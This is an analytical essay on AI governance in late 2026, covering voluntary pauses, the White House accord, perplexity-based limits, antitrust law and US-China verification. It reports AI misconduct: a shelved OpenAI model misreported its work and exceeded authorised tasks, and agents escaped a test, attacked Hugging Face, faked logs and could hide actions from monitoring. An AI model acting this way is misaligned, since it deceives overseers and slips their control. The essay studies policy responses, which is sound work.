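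During this pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was not the model that had got online. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes giving inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and that it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. OpenAI had made the model less prone to giving up on hard tasks, and Mint describes a trade-off between that persistence and staying within bounds.

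### Norms, liability or good business?

Commercial prudence explains the shelved release fairly well. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, and it would first harm the customers who gave it access to their files. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. A model that served its customers perfectly but could also coach a terrorist would better test the company's motives. If OpenAI held back such a model and visibly lost sales to a rival, commercial prudence would explain the decision much less well.

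Fear of liability is also a plausible explanation. By late September OpenAI faced a federal inquiry and questions from Congress. Once its own tests had revealed the deception, it could no longer claim that any resulting harm was unforeseeable, which would have helped anyone who later sued for negligence. But a company worried only about lawsuits would have had reason to keep the results quiet, and Jain discussed them with the Wall Street Journal. The September pause is also hard to attribute to pressure over that incident, because the pause began about five days before OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident. Still, the company had been under scrutiny since July and could expect the incident to come out eventually.

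Two competitors responded to similar failures in similar ways, though no statute clearly required them to, which is some evidence of a working norm. However, both had just had embarrassing incidents of their own. The evidence would be stronger if a developer with no such incident paused after learning of a rival's, or if developers criticised a competitor that did not pause. Stopping for 11 days to repair a security flaw is also ordinary engineering practice, so it is little evidence of whether a company would wait six months for a safeguard that nobody had invented yet.

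Internal documents could help distinguish these motives, and the federal subpoenas and state lawsuits of October may reveal some. Emails about sales forecasts or legal exposure would suggest a commercial or legal motive, while evidence that the safety team had the power to block a release would suggest a concern for safety. It would also help to know whether OpenAI set its standard for deception before it tested GPT-6.1 Astra. Under an if-then commitment, a company states its threshold in advance so that outsiders can see whether the company later changes it. Jain's "bar" may have been such a threshold, but public accounts of the decision do not link it to a published number. Whether OpenAI's staff kept using the shelved model also matters, because the July attack came from models that the public could not use.

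Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. This objection applies whatever the motive, because a company that stops voluntarily can restart when it wants. OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough to resume training. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

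## Proposals of autumn 2026 for limits shared by all developers

A developer that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, and it can restart whenever it likes. Between July and November 2026, AI company employees, two senior executives and the White House proposed ways for developers to act together. By early December, several leading American developers had agreed on controls and audits, but not on any limit to how capable their models may become or how fast they may improve.

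### From an employees' letter to a White House accord

Soon after OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, more than 1,100 people signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that the signatories were the engineers and executives closest to the technology, whereas outside critics were behind earlier letters. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) finds the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the administration had spent the previous two months restricting new models with few clear rules.

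AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. This requires a way to measure capability and someone to apply it, both of which the letter left to be decided later. Some signatories went further when speaking for themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI, quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared the coming acceleration of AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown.

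Anthropic's chief executive made a fuller proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI has been helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he fears it could advance faster than people's ability to control the results. He also thinks a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the internet's computers within six to 12 months. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. But he thinks today's models are good research subjects, so an extra year or two would be useful.

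Amodei wants each frontier developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that the evaluators can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. He also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", though he does not want to halt training. He wants democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

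He prefers regulation to voluntary limits because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, within three days of the essay he had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

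Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he cited Meta's delay of a model. His example shows that a company can hold back a model without an agreement, which Amodei does not deny. The two disagree about whether companies would still do so when they might lose the lead by delaying, and Meta's example cannot settle that because Meta was not in the lead.

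Two weeks later Zuckerberg, Amodei and Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

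A company could do all this and still train new models as fast as it liked, because the Accord sets no level of risk or capability at which work must stop. It also lets each company choose its own auditor and tests (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

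The Accord has no legal force, but the Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception case against a company that falsely told its customers it followed the Accord. The signatories accepted that lawmakers might later write the four layers into law. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the next proposal could be taken up at those meetings.

### Perplexity as a measure of progress

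On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. All developers would make an if-then commitment together, promising not to cross these limits until they can understand and monitor AI better. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and, according to Mint, wants developers to discuss it as part of their work under the Accord.

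Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If the text has N tokens, and the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their negative log-probabilities are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

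OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, measured on part of its own software code that it keeps out of the training data. The table converts these figures to perplexity, assuming they use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
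| Later models | below 0.80 | below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities of an unknown kind |

Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit at 0.70 would therefore guard against abilities that nobody can yet describe. It would be hard to show that 0.70 is dangerous but 0.72 is not.

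Perplexity does have an advantage over the compute thresholds in the European and American laws. Those thresholds become looser as algorithms improve, but better algorithms lower perplexity, so a perplexity limit would still catch the models they produce. Developers can also forecast the score. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how researchers predicted the model's final result on the company's code from runs that used up to 10,000 times less computation. A developer could therefore know before an expensive training run whether the model was likely to cross the limit.

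### What a perplexity limit would need

Developers would first have to agree on units, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 200 bits. If one developer's software splits the text into 100 tokens, the average loss is 2 bits per token and the perplexity is 4. If the other's splits it into 50 tokens, the average is 4 bits and the perplexity is 16. A promise not to go below a perplexity of 5 would rule out the first model but allow the second, though they are equally good. Developers could avoid this by dividing the total loss by something that doesn't depend on their software, such as the text's length in bytes. If the text is 400 bytes long, both models score 0.5 bits per byte.

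Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this unit in his reply to Pachocki, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In it, Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures can be compared because Microsoft splits text the way OpenAI does and OpenAI let it use the same test code, which Suleyman called a special case.

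The choice of test text also matters. OpenAI's models have probably learnt from code in OpenAI's style, even if not from the test code itself. An equally capable model from a rival might predict the test code less well, and so stay above a limit that OpenAI's model had crossed. A common test would need text that favours no developer, and probably several kinds of it.

A developer close to a perplexity limit would also have a reason to make its model look worse at prediction than it is. On ordinary benchmarks, developers want to look good, and critics worry that they have trained on the answers. Under a limit, a developer could instead remove text that resembles the test from the model's training data, which would raise its perplexity on the test while leaving most other abilities intact.

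A developer could also obey the limit and improve the model by other means. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki concedes that letting a model reason step by step makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. The same is true of giving it tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress between them came after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, it would have allowed most of that progress. This is a serious weakness in a measure meant to pace development. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to account for these improvements, but he does not say what the measurements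 are.

Small differences in the score may also matter more as models improve. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal predictor would make some mistakes, and nobody knows how low the score can go. If the lowest possible log-perplexity on OpenAI's test were 0.60, the fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error. A fall of only 0.06, from 0.76 to 0.70, would remove more than a third of what remained. People who disagree about the second decimal place could then be disagreeing about a large difference in ability. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, already suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

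Someone other than the developer would have to do the measuring. The evaluators in Amodei's plan could do it if developers let them test each model before later training alters it. They would need to keep the test text secret, so that developers couldn't train on it or around it, and replace it periodically. They would also need to run older models on each new text to keep the scores comparable. Ajeya Cotra of the research group METR, which already does such evaluations, called perplexity a natural measure to track and to set limits around.

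The proposal still lacks its two most important terms. Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date for one, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports. He also did not settle what developers would have to achieve before exceeding the limit. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but developers would have to agree on how good the successor must be. They could plant deceptions in test runs and count how many it catches, though planted deceptions may be easier to catch than real ones.

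### A waiting period between models

A week after Pachocki, Amodei (2026) set out five elements for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Full recursive self-improvement means that a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a 60-to-90-day wait before a new frontier model may help build the next one, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety research.

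In the extreme case where each model could build a better one instantly once the rules let it start, a 90-day wait would limit development to about four generations a year, a 60-day wait to about six, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait to about 26. The rule gives people time to study one model before it shapes the next, but it does not limit how much better each generation may be.

A waiting period is also easier to measure than intelligence. The New Indian Express objects that nobody outside a data centre can tell whether the centre is training a successor or answering users' questions, but evaluators inside the company could check the dates and see which models its researchers had used. They would still have to decide when a revised model counts as a new one, and developers would have an interest in calling their models revisions.

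Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google, a rival, had meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

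In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz still finds Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for the systems it is trying to build. He notes that Amodei wants the five elements to be a minimum, and opposes any broad federal override of state law. The Democratic majorities elected in November may be more receptive than the last Congress, but Trump still opposes broad restrictions.

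### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. For most such agreements, courts weigh the benefits against the harm, but they condemn some kinds without hearing the parties' reasons. An agreement between competitors to limit output is the standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might treat a joint pause as such an agreement, since developers would be agreeing to stop making and selling products.

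The legal risk depends on how developers design the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models, and all of them resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. If each company instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failure still delays another's product. A formal agreement between the companies carries the most legal risk. Notification, verification and penalties for leaving would make it credible but would also help a plaintiff prove that the rivals had an agreement.

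Developers would reply that they were protecting the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers used this argument to defend a ban on competitive bidding, claiming that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected it as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who had no part in the agreement. But a company's lawyers would also have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who could sue even if the federal government decided not to.

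An agreement among developers to respect a perplexity limit would be close to the legally riskiest design. The president's signature on the Accord would not protect them if they made the agreement at an Accord meeting. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust law may also deter much milder cooperation, such as joint testing and sharing information about risks.

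The government could remove much of this obstacle. Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers can discuss joint limits. The Justice Department and the FTC are reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors and could say when they would weigh a safety agreement on its merits. Existing statutes only partly protect joint research, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that orders developers to stop at stated thresholds, since companies that obey an order are not conspiring, but he considers such a statute unlikely soon. Developers may lawfully lobby for one together.

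This complicates the claim that law needs shared norms. Developers can spread a norm of publishing safety reports by copying one another, but they may need legal permission before they can start a norm of holding back together.

### Who would gain, and who would stay outside

Such agreements are suspect under competition law because leading companies often want to end competition, and critics of pacing suspect the same motive here. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic and other established companies because newcomers could not afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that one of METR's funders was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Karpf (2026),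 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for the race to slow down.

A regulator might not reassure everyone. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told readers of Freedom Bunker in effect that Amodei has written at length about making AI trustworthy but not about the officials who could switch it off.

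The charge of entrenchment is more convincing against rules that require audits and evaluators than against a limit on capability. Audits and evaluators cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. If they cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of turnover for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, but half of it for a start-up with a turnover of $40 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California does for most of its duties. A limit on capability stops the leaders first and lets everyone behind them catch up. With a limit of 0.70, Microsoft, whose model is at 0.819, could go on improving it for longer than OpenAI, which has already reached 0.76. A wish to stay ahead would not easily explain, on its own, why OpenAI suggested such a limit.

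Leading developers could still benefit from a shared limit. They would save money on training and keep their customers, much as members of a cartel do. They could also press for a limit just behind their newest model. If the rules exempted existing models, the leader would keep a model that nobody else was allowed to match. Developers would have to decide what happens to models already past the limit, which Pachocki does not discuss.

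Any agreement would also leave out some developers. The Accord's signatories are all American. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, and the heads of AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Signatures are a poor guide to cooperation, since Microsoft, which had not signed, later published its perplexity score, and Google kept releasing models after signing. Developers of open models are a harder case because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Whether Chinese developers would take part depends largely on their government.

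Publishing scores could help even before anyone agrees on a limit. In June Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A developer in that position is in an assurance game, where caution is the better choice if it is confident enough that its rivals will be cautious too. Comparable scores would help it see how fast those rivals were moving.

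Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. He thinks securities law may be keeping Anthropic silent, because it recently sold shares to the public and is in a quiet period until 14 December. In its filing for that sale, Anthropic told investors that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

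## The United States and China: talks, an incident channel and the problem of checking

Chinese developers are unlikely to accept a shared limit on frontier AI without their government's approval, and American developers will not keep to one for long if they believe China is ignoring it. Any such limit therefore depends on both governments. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to the American side, they also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions. They have not announced any limit on how capable AI may become.

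### From Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in writing. The promise was easy to make because neither country was likely to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no way to check compliance. Officials had held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva that May, but there was no second round before Biden left office.

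Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials saw the talks partly as a way to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first round in New York in September. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. AI safety and tariffs are therefore being negotiated together, and a dispute over one could interrupt talks on the other.

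| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a mechanism for communicating about incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans always take part in military decisions, and the two countries will have "joint guardrails" | The two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

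The two accounts of the Washington summit differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's foreign ministry continued to call it AI. Both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel, and both expected another exchange in November.

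Accounts differ more about Shenzhen, where the leaders met for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent gave the fullest American account on television the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said first that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and later that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The second rule is much narrower, because an army could obey it while letting software choose every target in an operation a general had approved. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the administration has not explained whether approval of a whole operation would be enough. It adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems.

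No written statement after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The promise Biden obtained was narrower, but both governments publicly endorsed it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The machine might then in effect make the decisions, even with a human involved in each one.

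Trump went further than Bessent and announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November, but he and Xi seem to have agreed only that guardrails are desirable. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which relied on Reuters.

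It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but by early December there was no public account of a meeting. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange, but they have not said so.

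### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and enters the control system of a Chinese power grid. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and might mistake it for an attack. A quick message explaining that the agent had escaped, and how to shut it out, could prevent retaliation.

The governments would first have to define a reportable incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for this. California's SB 53 would be a poor model because its definition depends mostly on death, injury or large-scale damage, and a break-in that hurts nobody can still look like preparation for war. The United States and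 the Soviet Union adopted a better test in 1971, when each agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI version might cover any entry by a runaway agent into the other country's military, government or infrastructure networks, whatever the damage.

An incident channel is also useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two countries had a military telephone link. The AI channel would need staff on duty at all hours who know enough about AI to understand an alert and have the authority to pass it on. They would also need a quick way to reach the armed forces, which would probably decide whether an intrusion is an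 attack. In September the governments agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but they have not explained how it would connect to the AI channel.

A deadline for alerts is hard to set because the developer usually learns of an incident before its government does. Reports under California's law go to a state office rather than the federal government, and OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare break-in. Alerts could arrive within hours only if a national law required developers to monitor their agents and report escapes almost immediately, and Congress has not passed such a law.

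Finally, both governments would need protection against misuse of the alerts. A useful alert may have to describe the flaw that let the agent in, and the receiving government could exploit the same flaw elsewhere before anyone repaired it. A standard form could reduce this danger by asking only for the time, the affected systems and the means of stopping the agent. The receiving government could also treat the alert as a confession and impose sanctions. A promise not to punish a country for what it reports would reduce that risk. A government that had deliberately attacked could also send an alert blaming a runaway agent. Guarding against this would require an exchange of activity logs that the victim could compare with its own, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their logs.

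None of these four elements is public. Bessent has said only that each government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. According to EconoTimes, public statements do not specify the staff, the threshold or the response to an alert. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Officials may have settled some of this in private, since governments often keep the details of crisis channels secret. But developers would need to know at least the definition and the deadline to supply the information.

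### Reasons for restraint and for rivalry

Bessent set out the American case for cooperation in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange need not conflict with Trump's refusal in September to "open it up" to China, because a country can share methods of testing for dangerous abilities without sharing the model.

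Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times (2026). Beijing also has economic reasons for good relations. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop American export controls from escalating. It also does not want Washington to become the only place where AI rules are made. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the talks an important path but insisted that the United Nations be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

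Neither government has offered to slow down. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was ahead and intended to stay there. In Shenzhen he again opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. The Chinese statements on the talks in Washington and Shenzhen propose communication and human control but do not mention a slower pace.

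On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Earlier controls had mostly stopped companies from shipping chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The new rule restricts that remote access. Nvidia had meanwhile stopped shipping the H200, the most advanced chip that Washington still allowed China to buy under licence, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the American measures "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". On 1 December China's commerce ministry described the new rule as an attempt to suppress the country's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

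Export controls give the United States some influence. If Chinese developers have fewer chips, they may train large models more slowly, and Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. But as Trump has said, China will make its own chips if it cannot buy American ones. The controls also make American proposals for restraint look like another way of keeping China behind.

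A ceiling on capability would stop the leaders first, so Trump would have trouble reconciling it with his promise to stay ahead. A freeze on the number of chips would preserve the American advantage, and Beijing could reasonably regard it as a disguised export control. China is also unlikely to welcome limits that democracies draw up first and then present to it, as might happen under Amodei's plan. On 16 November, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive groups, according to *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet 第一财经.

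### How much checking is enough

Verification means checking whether the other side is keeping an agreement instead of taking its word for it. It does not have to be perfect. In the assurance game, where each player prefers mutual caution to racing ahead, a player should be cautious if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to be cautious too.

Suppose that A starts at 40 per cent and sends inspectors. They always clear an honest B, and they catch a cheating B 70 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the probability that B is cautious becomes

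0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.69

which is enough for A to hold back. But this assumes that a cautious A facing a fast B gets a payoff of 0. If falling behind would be a disaster with a payoff of −8, A needs to be 90 per cent confident, and the inspectors would have to catch about 93 per cent of cheats. People who think the first country to build a much more powerful AI would dominate the other will therefore demand far stricter inspections than people who think a lead is worth a few months of sales.

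### What inspectors could count

Most proposals focus on computation because it requires physical equipment. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could combine a register of chips with records of what the chips had done. Later proposals add more checks but keep these basic steps.

| What they count | How they could check it | What might stay hidden | What a country would reveal |
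|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory records, serial numbers and site visits | Smuggled chips and secret production | The size of its chip industry and its reserves |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use and site visits | Small sites, or sites inside other industrial buildings | Locations that an enemy could sabotage |
| Training runs | Records kept by the chips, and repeats of part of the training | Better algorithms, or training made to look like ordinary use | Training methods, data and possibly military work |

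Inspectors would start by counting chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced chips that American developers use, so its records would cover most of those. Counting China's own chips would require access to Chinese factories. Export controls complicate the count, because Beijing would have to declare chips that reached China illegally. The November rule may make counting harder still, because a Chinese company that can no longer rent chips abroad has more reason to use chips at home, where foreigners cannot easily see them.

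The next step is to find the data centres. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, therefore takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 45 megawatts. A site that size needs a large grid connection and cooling plant, which satellites can often see. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only a tenth of the chips and 4.5 megawatts, so it would be much easier to hide in an ordinary industrial building. If algorithms continue to improve at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that needs the larger site today will need only the smaller one in about 27 months.

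Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips were doing. In Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer keeps a record of its training runs, and inspectors compare that record with the fingerprints on a random sample of chips. If a secret run used a fraction f of the declared chips, and each of those chips kept a fingerprint of it, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of s chips is

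P = 1 − (1 − f)^s

Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly used 20,000 of them for a training run, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about five months. Then f, the fraction of declared chips used in the run, is 0.02, and a sample of 150 chips would expose the run with a probability of about 95 per cent. Inspectors could therefore check the declared chips with a small sample, but no sample of those chips would reveal a run on undeclared ones.

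Inspectors could check that a developer's training record is genuine by repeating a short part of the training and comparing the results. They would need the developer's code and data, which neither country would want to show the other. One solution is a secure computer, built and examined by both sides, that performs the check and reports only whether the results match. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually use such approaches to verify limits on large-scale AI without exposing secrets, but warn that many of the tools do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

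Both countries would also need to trust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips should report their location. Nvidia denied having any. China would presumably be just as suspicious of American monitoring features in an arms-control agreement, and the United States would not rely on a monitor made by Huawei. The two countries would probably have to build the devices together, or inspect each other's designs and take apart finished units chosen at random.

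Inspections could also rely on people instead of devices. Embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed could notice an undeclared project that doesn't appear in chip records. Beijing would be very unlikely to let American evaluators work inside DeepSeek, but it might accept nationals of a third country or staff of an international agency.

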